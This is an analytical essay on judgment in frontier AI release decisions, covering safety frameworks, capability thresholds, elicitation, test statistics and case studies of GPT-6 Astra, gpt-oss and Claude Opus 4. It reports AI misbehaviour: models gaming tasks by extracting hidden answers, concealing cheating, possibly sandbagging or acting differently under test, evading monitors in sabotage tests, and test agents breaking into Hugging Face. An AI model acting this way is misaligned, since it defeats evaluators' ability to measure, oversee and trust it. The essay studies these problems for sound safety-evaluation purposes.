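# Expert judgment in decisions to release frontier AI models

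## How AI companies decide whether a model is safe to release

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Before releasing one, its developer has to decide whether it could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by breaking into critical computer systems on its own. The leading developers explain how they decide this in a safety framework, a published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models.

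Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed that December, calling its framework "a living document", and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its own in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent AI evaluator METR, lists twelve companies with frameworks, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on the frameworks. The first three companies have all rewritten theirs, and the current versions date from July 2026 (Anthropic), April 2025 (OpenAI) and April 2026 (Google).

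Many of the steps that decide a release under a framework are judgment calls, meaning that people must weigh the evidence because the written rules and the measurements do not settle the decision.

### From threat model to publication

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The decision is convenient to study because the company published four accounts of it in under a month.

Companies start with a threat model, an account of who could do what harm with a model, and how. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three areas where a model could cause such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Other companies' lists differ. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers harmful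 manipulation, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyberattacks, the area in which OpenAI was most worried about Astra.

For each threat, the company sets a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protections once a model reaches it. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs).

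Companies next test the model for dangerous capabilities. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will look less capable in a test than it is, so testers have to find ways to make it show its full ability, which is called capability elicitation. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks). It runs automated tests first and, if they leave doubt, can order slower "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or studies in a biology laboratory. OpenAI still treats each round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, because outsiders may later find better techniques.

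Testers hope to end with a rule-out, a finding that the model is below the threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra based on its test results and expert assessments. Companies often respond to such a result with a precautionary classification, which means they treat the model as above the threshold without having shown that it is. After three more weeks of testing, OpenAI went further and concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

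A model over a threshold needs safeguards, including training to refuse harmful requests, filters on inputs and outputs, limits on who gets access, monitoring, and security to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. In tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used filters and monitoring as backups to the refusals, and at first allowed only a small group of testers to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

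Companies have to judge whether the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are counted, is low enough. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It sets a target for how well each safeguard should work, but its Safety Advisory Group, a body of senior staff, has to assess whether all of them together meet this standard. A named person or body then signs off, which means formally approving the risk assessment or the release. At OpenAI the company's leadership signs off, and at Anthropic the chief executive does so together with an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer.

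As the last step, a company publishes a system card for each major model, reporting its tests and findings. OpenAI published Astra's system card alongside its *Safety overview* (2026), which reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), has separate sections on threat modelling, capability elicitation, threshold assessment and outside testing. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the risk from all its models together.

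Companies sometimes repeat these steps or take them out of order. Google repeats parts of the assessment on successive versions of a model, and OpenAI began strengthening Astra's safeguards before it had determined whether the model crossed the threshold.

### The if-then idea

The early frameworks used a simpler rule: a test result above a set threshold would trigger a set response. Looking back in February 2026, Anthropic called these rules "conditional, or if-then, commitments" (Anthropic, 2026). For example, if a model exceeded a certain level of ability in biology, the company had to adopt a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic numbered these sets as AI Safety Levels, so a model might move from ASL-2 to ASL-3.

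In the first version of its policy, Anthropic tried to set mechanical rules for when a model needed more safeguards. It specified its tests in advance, planned to have its board approve them, and ran them every three months. It also wanted a sixfold margin of further scaling between the tested model and the threshold, so that the next model would not cross the threshold unnoticed. The rules were meant to bind the company, so that a team that wanted to launch a model would first have to build the safeguards. Anthropic also hoped that rivals and governments would act at the same thresholds. OpenAI's early framework had a simpler rule: until April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, the company said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk".

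OpenAI still has an if-then rule for Critical cyber capability. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

This rule was applied in the case of Astra, but the response was less clear-cut than the rule's wording. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause was also a response to a separate incident, in which OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, while smaller runs and tests continued under stricter controls. It restarted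 a large run on 28 August.

OpenAI slowed down and at times stopped completely, which the rule allowed. For most of August, it had not been able to rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, but it had not found that Astra had done so. The rule also requires a halt only until suitable safeguards have been specified in writing, and OpenAI writes them itself. Deciding what the rule required therefore took nearly as much interpretation as deciding whether it applied.

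### Why fixed lines gave way to judgment

Companies describe thresholds in words that experts can interpret differently. Anthropic's threshold for known types of biological and chemical weapon covers AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use them. OpenAI's covers AI that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools of 2021. Two biologists could agree on every number in a trial and still disagree about whether the help was significant. Thresholds that include a number also leave room for interpretation. Anthropic ties one of its thresholds to a doubling of the pace of AI progress, but it has reworded that threshold twice since February 2026 and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

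The tests have also become less useful because many models reach the top score, a problem called saturation. A saturated test can no longer be used to distinguish between them. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. A low score used to support a strong argument that the risk was low, but a high score does not support an equally strong argument that the risk is high, since answering questions about pathogens is much easier than making one. Anthropic calls the range between these two cases a "zone of ambiguity" and says it found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

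OpenAI's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI could not rely on this score because the answers might have been in Astra's training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor on this test and also found two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both. This is impressive evidence, but OpenAI's threshold requires the ability to attack "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI weighed all the evidence it had and judged that Astra met the threshold.

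A company cannot directly test how much harm its model would do in the hands of, for example, a terrorist group, so it has to use indirect measures. Better tests can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. OpenAI describes its automated tests as measuring "proxies" for a threshold. Its biological tests, for instance, cover laboratory troubleshooting and the other stages of making a weapon. Anthropic supported a more realistic study, a large trial in a working laboratory, but found the results ambiguous. It added that such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

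Anthropic had begun to move away from fixed tests well before this. In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that predefined tests might miss new risks or set off false alarms. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks instead for "a strong case for safety", and admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

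The other companies also rely on judgment. OpenAI uses the results of its automated tests to inform a "holistic judgment". Google says that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. None of the companies seems to regard this as ideal. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy updates that ruling out Claude Opus 4.6's ability to automate AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

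### Rules against discretion

Much of the case for discretion comes from Anthropic's experience. Rules that a company writes early become outdated. Anthropic's first policy would have automatically required stricter safeguards once a model showed certain abilities to copy itself and survive on its own. A year later, Anthropic had decided that those abilities did not warrant the safeguards at the level it had first set. The policy's three-month testing schedule also pushed teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. In 2024, Anthropic technically violated the policy by finishing a round of testing three days late because staff were improving their capability elicitation, which made the test better.

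Companies may also game fixed thresholds. If crossing one triggers expensive safeguards or even a pause, the company has a reason not to declare that it has crossed. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, list this among Anthropic's justifications for its 2026 rewrite. The problem is real, but it arises only because the company that pays for the safeguards also decides whether it has crossed the threshold, so it could equally be an argument for having someone else decide.

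The argument for fixed rules is that companies with discretion will loosen their standards under competitive pressure, and recent policy changes give it some support. In 2025, OpenAI replaced its "medium risk" limit with a policy that lets it release riskier models if the safeguards are good enough. The new policy also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, although it must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, must say so publicly, and must stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic made a similar change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped that language. Anthropic argued that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful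 ones set the pace.

That reasoning may well be right, but both companies gave themselves more discretion as their models approached the levels at which the old limits would have constrained them, as a defender of rules would have predicted. Anthropic also says that having to comply with ASL-3 under the old rule pushed it to develop better filters for weapons-related content, which it put into use in May 2025. It is also hard to hold a company to a vague standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post criticizing the 2025 revision, argues that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

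Williams and Freund somewhat reluctantly support the Anthropic rewrite. They disliked the loss of the pause commitment at first, but they had already thought that Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and earlier versions contained an escape clause in case a competitor pressed ahead. They would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave in place a promise it will not follow, and they value the new Risk Reports. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

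Even the strictest rule requires somebody to decide whether its condition is met, so rules and judgment do not seem to be alternatives. But a rule can fix the consequence in advance, so that people who reach an unwelcome finding do not also choose what follows from it. The frameworks have also become looser about fixing consequences, which makes the quality of the judgments matter more.

### The four judgment points

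The table gives the companies' current wording at the four points where a release most depends on judgment. "RSO" is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic has no separate standard for capability elicitation, so its entry on that point is the nearest general promise. Google's wording on approval comes from a note about low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

| Judgment point | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
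|---|---|---|---|
| Was capability elicitation adequate? | "significant effort into investigating" | "approximate the full capability" | "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" |
| Is the threshold crossed? | "whether we believe we've crossed relevant thresholds" | "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" | "assess the proximity of the model to the CCL" |
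| Is the residual risk acceptable? | "justified by corresponding benefits" | "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" | "brought the residual risk of harm to an acceptable level" |
| Who approves? | "The CEO and RSO will make the ultimate determination" | "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations" | "the appropriate governance function" |

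## Judging whether tests have shown all a model can do

Passing a test of a dangerous ability shows that a model has it, but a model may fail either because it lacks the ability or because its testers gave it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. A test score is therefore only a lower bound on what a model can do. To rule out a dangerous ability, a company has to rely on failed tests, so it must first judge whether its capability elicitation (its attempt to draw out the model's full abilities) was good enough for those failures to count as evidence.

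A model can fail a test for reasons other than a lack of ability, and its score alone doesn't show why it failed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, analysed 6,390 transcripts from its automated safety tests. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that some models refused the task and others had trouble with their tools.

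### What raises a score

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, lists common ways to get more out of a finished model. Testers can prompt the model to break a task into steps, give it a command line or internet access, or collect several answers and pick the best. They can also build a scaffold that makes the model revise its work, or have several copies criticise each other. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved models about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. It calls the work "part science, part craft" and warns that methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. In its checklist, AISI tells researchers to exhaust the prompting techniques that could help, but researchers still have to decide when they have done so.

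A model's refusals can hide an ability completely. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss model on written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the team trained it further, partly to stop it refusing, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20%.

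Older models tended to get stuck on long tasks, so testers could cap the length of a run without missing much of what the models could do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, found that this no longer holds for hacking tasks. Recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than typical tests allow. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

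AISI gives a hypothetical case in which a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, which could put it over a capability threshold. In AISI's data, the success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. In the hypothetical case, that means roughly five percentage points per doubling, so the next five points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. The expense is manageable, since an average run at AISI's limit cost around $10. But a curve of this shape has no obvious stopping point, so the testers have to choose one.

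In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in other fields. They ran six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and added AISI's data on two sets of cyber tasks. All six models used the same scaffold and could submit answers repeatedly. In one condition, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was right; in the other, it was told only that the answer had been saved. Newer models usually gained more from large budgets, so a limit that was harmless when testing last year's model could hide a good deal of what this year's can do. The team also warns that a shared set-up makes scores comparable but doesn't guarantee that any of them shows all a model can do.

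Tight token limits also cut off the hardest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled human would take. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model did it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated the length of cyber task, in human hours, that the best models could complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

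More computing time does not always improve a model's score. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing time helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. This fits a result from Wallace and colleagues, who had gpt-oss answer biology questions many times and found that taking the most common answer did not improve its performance. A low score in biology may therefore be a little more trustworthy than a low score in hacking, at least when the concern is that the test allowed too little computing time.

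### How many attempts to allow

Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 2% of single attempts. The chance that it fails all of 100 independent attempts is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%, so it has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester could truthfully report a success rate of either 2% or 87%, depending on whether the model gets one attempt or 100.

Whether a model's success rate on a single attempt or over many attempts matters more depends on how many failures the attacker can tolerate. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private computer can fail 99 times and lose only money, while an intruder on a live network may get caught after the first mistake. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. They thought that a well-resourced attacker might manage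 this many attempts in a closed environment, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on live systems. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgment about attackers that no test of the model could settle.

The 87% figure also holds only if the attempts are independent. If the model fails because of the same misunderstanding every time, 100 attempts are hardly better than one. An average success rate of 2% across 50 tasks could also mean that the model always solves one task and never solves the other 49, in which case further attempts would add nothing, so testers need to look at the results for each task.

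Suppose a model fails all 50 of its trials. If its true success rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 5.8%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 6%. But a model with a 5.8% success rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. To bring the bound below 2%, the testers would need 149 failures in a row, and to bring it below 0.1%, about 3,000.

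The bound also applies only to the set-up that the testers used. A better scaffold might raise the success rate from 1% to 20%, and 50 failures with the old scaffold are no evidence against that. The 95% confidence level accounts only for chance in the trials. Running more trials tightens the bound for the set-up they used, but the testers still have to judge whether an untried set-up would do much better.

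### What the frameworks require

OpenAI's framework is the most specific of the three main ones on this point. OpenAI promises to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best available scaffolding and the highest-capability settings. It also promises to tailor its methods to the access that users will get, for example by fine-tuning the model if it plans to release the weights. The tests are meant to approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could get out of the model.

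This standard still leaves a lot open. What testers must do depends on the adversary they assume, since a government might retrain a model but a lone novice is unlikely to. "Best presently-available scaffolds" could mean the best that OpenAI owns, that anyone has published, or that a team could build in the weeks before a launch. Google's promise of "appropriate" scaffolding and computing power leaves even more to the testers' judgment, as does Anthropic's "significant effort". None of these phrases sets a number of attempts, a token budget or a rule for when to stop.

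Testers may also run out of time. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) notes that testing before a release sometimes takes place under significant time constraints. It compares recent reports with STREAM, a proposed checklist of what developers should disclose about their tests. AISI found that some organisations report their limits on tokens, time and cost, but not consistently. If a system card omits those limits, readers cannot tell whether a low score is due to a weak model or to limited testing.

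After a release, far more people will try to draw out a model's capabilities than worked on testing it. A version that does not refuse requests gives testers some advantage over ordinary users, but the advantage largely disappears when a company publishes the weights, because users can then make such a version themselves.

### The gpt-oss fine-tuning study

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They were simulating an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

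OpenAI researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. In early experiments, it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, plant errors in real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges and kept a harder, professional-level set for the final test.

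The biology training improved the model's results on many tests, but the model still fell short of experts at debugging protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. The cybersecurity training made little difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, and browsing rarely helped. The team also tried imitating successful solutions and ways of choosing the best of several attempts, but no method added more than four percentage points. In the simulated networks, no model completed any task without hints.

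OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach the High threshold in either area. The study is good evidence for that conclusion because OpenAI used its own best training methods, which few attackers could match, and because several methods in cybersecurity all reached the same limit.

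Wallace and colleagues list several reasons their tests may not have shown all that gpt-oss can do. Their training sets were small and contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolds were simple, and they did not try restoring the biology data that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training. Their argument also relies on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. If OpenAI underestimated o3, the mistake would carry over to the assessment of gpt-oss.

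METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release. It pointed out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the assessment depended heavily on the fourth, a protocol-debugging test called ProtocolQA. METR made 17 recommendations, limited to changes achievable within 14 business days, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. In response, OpenAI added the training on planted errors, published refusal rates, and showed for one test how scores changed with more computing time. It also reran all its models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA, because an earlier version had overstated performance.

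METR also asked what result would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not disclose them. Without the thresholds, it is hard to judge whether the capability elicitation was adequate. If elicitation understated the model's score by five points, that would matter a great deal if the model was four points below the threshold, but very little if it was 40 points below. METR also noted that the study's threat model did not cover a biology start-up heavily retraining the model for its own purposes and then publishing the retrained model.

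### Assurances and safety margins

Outside testers of a closed model usually cannot see how the developer trained it, so they may not know why its scores might be misleading. METR tried to fill this gap when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. Its *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI answered a new "assurance checklist", and that the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Lucas Sato of METR later explained that METR had redacted the checklist's specific wording from its public report, but said that no redaction affected the conclusions. The checklist depends on the developer being honest and knowing its own model well, so it is weaker evidence than an inspection, but it commits the developer to specific answers.

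Testers can also allow for missed ability by setting the warning threshold well below the level of ability they consider dangerous. METR (2024) meant its early test protocol "only as a conservative early warning", and Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold margin for further scaling. To choose a margin, testers need to know roughly how much ability they might have missed. If better techniques can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, a sixfold margin covers only the bottom of that range. The comparison is rough because the two figures may use slightly different scales, and Anthropic's margin also had to allow for the next model.

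Other estimates of the gap vary even more. When AISI raised token budgets from 1 million to 10 million, scores on software tasks rose by about 25%. A similar increase did not raise scores on HealthBench, while the twentyfold increase on cyber tasks let models complete tasks seven times as long. No single margin would suit all these tests. A margin also requires a numerical threshold, and companies now describe their thresholds in words. OpenAI sets numerical warning levels for its automated tests, and these could include a margin, but METR's experience with gpt-oss suggests that outsiders may not be able to check whether they do.

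### Models that recognise tests

The statistics above assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. A model might instead deliberately do worse in the test, which researchers call sandbagging. It might also notice that it is being tested and become more cautious, without intending to mislead. In both cases the testers record failures that do not reflect a lack of ability, and repeating the trial produces more of them.

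There is some evidence of the milder problem. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes METR's finding that GPT-5 refused more often when a label in the task suggested a test of dangerous cyber capabilities, even though METR called the label a "somewhat unconvincing" lure. METR also found that GPT-5 rarely mentioned the label in its final output.

OpenAI treats sandbagging as a research topic and has not set thresholds for it. If a model does sandbag, OpenAI's framework suggests either finding an elicitation method that overcomes this or assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without sandbagging. The second option is cautious, but it requires someone to estimate the bound without measuring it.

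METR's main check on GPT-5 was to have an AI system review the model's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also caught many cases of cheating. In related work, METR found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automated monitor reading that reasoning could almost always detect that the model had used it. The method should therefore be better at catching elaborate deception than at catching a simple habit that needs little reasoning.

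A model's reasoning is less reliable as evidence if the developer has trained it to look good, because the model may have learned to hide its intentions. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it credited OpenAI with avoiding such training. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, which METR found partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. A clean record could therefore come from either a safe model or a very deceptive one, and METR thinks evaluators cannot tell them apart through ordinary pre-release testing.

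### Why measurement got harder in 2026

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating also made its time horizon score unreliable. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete half the time. METR found more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

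METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left no data on several of the most informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

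METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded, based on other scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress, that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This judgment was probably sound, since Sol seemed close to its predecessors. But the trend is poor evidence against a sudden jump in capabilities, the case where ruling out a threshold matters most.

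METR has also been running out of hard tasks. In January 2026 it increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026), but the larger set was nearly saturated by the time of its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

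Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results suggest that models are still weaker at judgment than at coding. But the harder tests also depend more on human judgment, because METR had to rely on its own staff's opinions to score the evaluation designs and on estimates of how long people would need for the longest tasks.

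Even ordinary human timings are an unreliable basis for measuring models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. Counting failed human attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of ten hours could really be anywhere from about four to 23. The estimated speed of progress was much more stable, with the doubling time changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That is useful for forecasting, but a company deciding whether to rule out a capability needs to know the level its model has reached. The trend may also be robust only to errors in the human timings, since progress over the past year on AISI's cyber tasks looked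 about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

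## Judging whether a biological or cyber threshold has been crossed

After testing a model, a company has to decide whether the scores and expert opinions show that it has crossed a threshold written in words. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the threshold that mattered for Claude Opus 4. A model crosses it if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic technical education in getting, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To apply this, someone has to decide how much help is significant and what the person could have done alone.

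OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, so a model can cross it without adding anything to what rival models already offer. A model reaches the much higher Critical level for biology if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human involvement once it has the equipment. In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it can automate either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws.

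### Mixed evidence on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 safeguards. For most of the biology tests in the system card, Anthropic stated what result would have raised or settled its concern.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, with and without the model | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control group's score; significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
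| Long virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the line |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Evading DNA screening | Working design that evades several screening methods | Working designs or evasion, never both |
| General laboratory biology | Human level on all four parts | Three of four |

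Opus 4 clearly crossed two of the seven lines, and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already crossed one of those, the virology questions.

Question tests are cheap to run and make models easy to compare, but the choice of cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. The virology questions come from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Anthropic set its cutoff at the average expert score, whereas OpenAI, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), used 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. A model scoring 25% would exceed Anthropic's cutoff but not OpenAI's. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, also doubt that some of these tests resemble real work. One popular test requires the model to find errors planted in published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

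A trial that compares people with and without the model matches the threshold's wording more closely, because it directly measures how much the model helps. Few companies had run one by mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credits only Anthropic, out of seven companies, with doing so. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, compared with 63% for those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed.

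The resulting ratio of about 2.5 was barely within the range that Anthropic considered acceptable. If the control group had averaged 22%, the same Opus 4 score would have given a ratio of almost 2.9, which is above that range. Anthropic said that a score five times the control group's would show significant extra risk. Ho and Berg noticed that five times a control score of 25% is 125%, which the trial could never have produced if scores stop at 100%. Anthropic's alternative threshold, an apparent rise of 80 percentage points, was also impossible to reach from 25%. Anthropic cautioned that a written plan is a weak proxy for a real attempt, which takes hands-on skill, materials and persistence.

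Expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous help, had no numerical threshold. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned Opus 4 over three days. They found substantially more risk in some parts of the path to a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Whether the model gives significant help depends on whether a novice would notice the errors and get past them, which conversations run by experts can't easily show.

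Anthropic decided that it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, citing the model's clear improvement over Sonnet 3.7 and outside testers who found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. It reached the opposite conclusion about Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64% on the long virology tasks, above the 50% rule-out line but, as Anthropic stressed, below the 80% rule-in line. Other evidence supported the decision about Sonnet 4, including a ratio of only 1.7 in the planning trial, and it may well have been right. But both models scored between the two lines on the second virology task, and Anthropic treated this as grounds for more concern about Opus 4 and as reassurance about Sonnet 4.

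### Precaution as a decision rule

Anthropic's policy at the time required stricter safeguards for any model that had reached a threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" one. Anthropic therefore had to apply these safeguards when it lacked the evidence to show that a model didn't need them.

Decision theory shows when this makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that the model is over the threshold, *M* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and *F* the loss from adding them if it is not. The company should add the safeguards when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the company should add them once *p* exceeds 1%. Anthropic did not publish a value of *p* for Opus 4, but a precise value is unnecessary if *M* is large enough.

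In May 2025 a false alarm looked likely to do fairly little harm. Anthropic expected its new filters to add moderate computing costs and to block some legitimate questions on a narrow range of topics. It had started preparing the safeguards after releasing Sonnet 3.7, and it wanted practice running them before it needed them. A miss could do enormous harm. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, described the danger as a novice terrorist like Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, being able to make a much more destructive weapon.

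A company can also remove protections that prove unnecessary, but it cannot take back harmful instructions that someone has already used. Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Ho and Berg, who work at the research organisation Epoch AI, broadly accept this reasoning. They found no strong evidence that language models could help amateurs build biological weapons, and they note that the tests largely left out physical laboratory skill and access to equipment. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified, because such limited tests could not rule out the danger either.

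### OpenAI's High classifications

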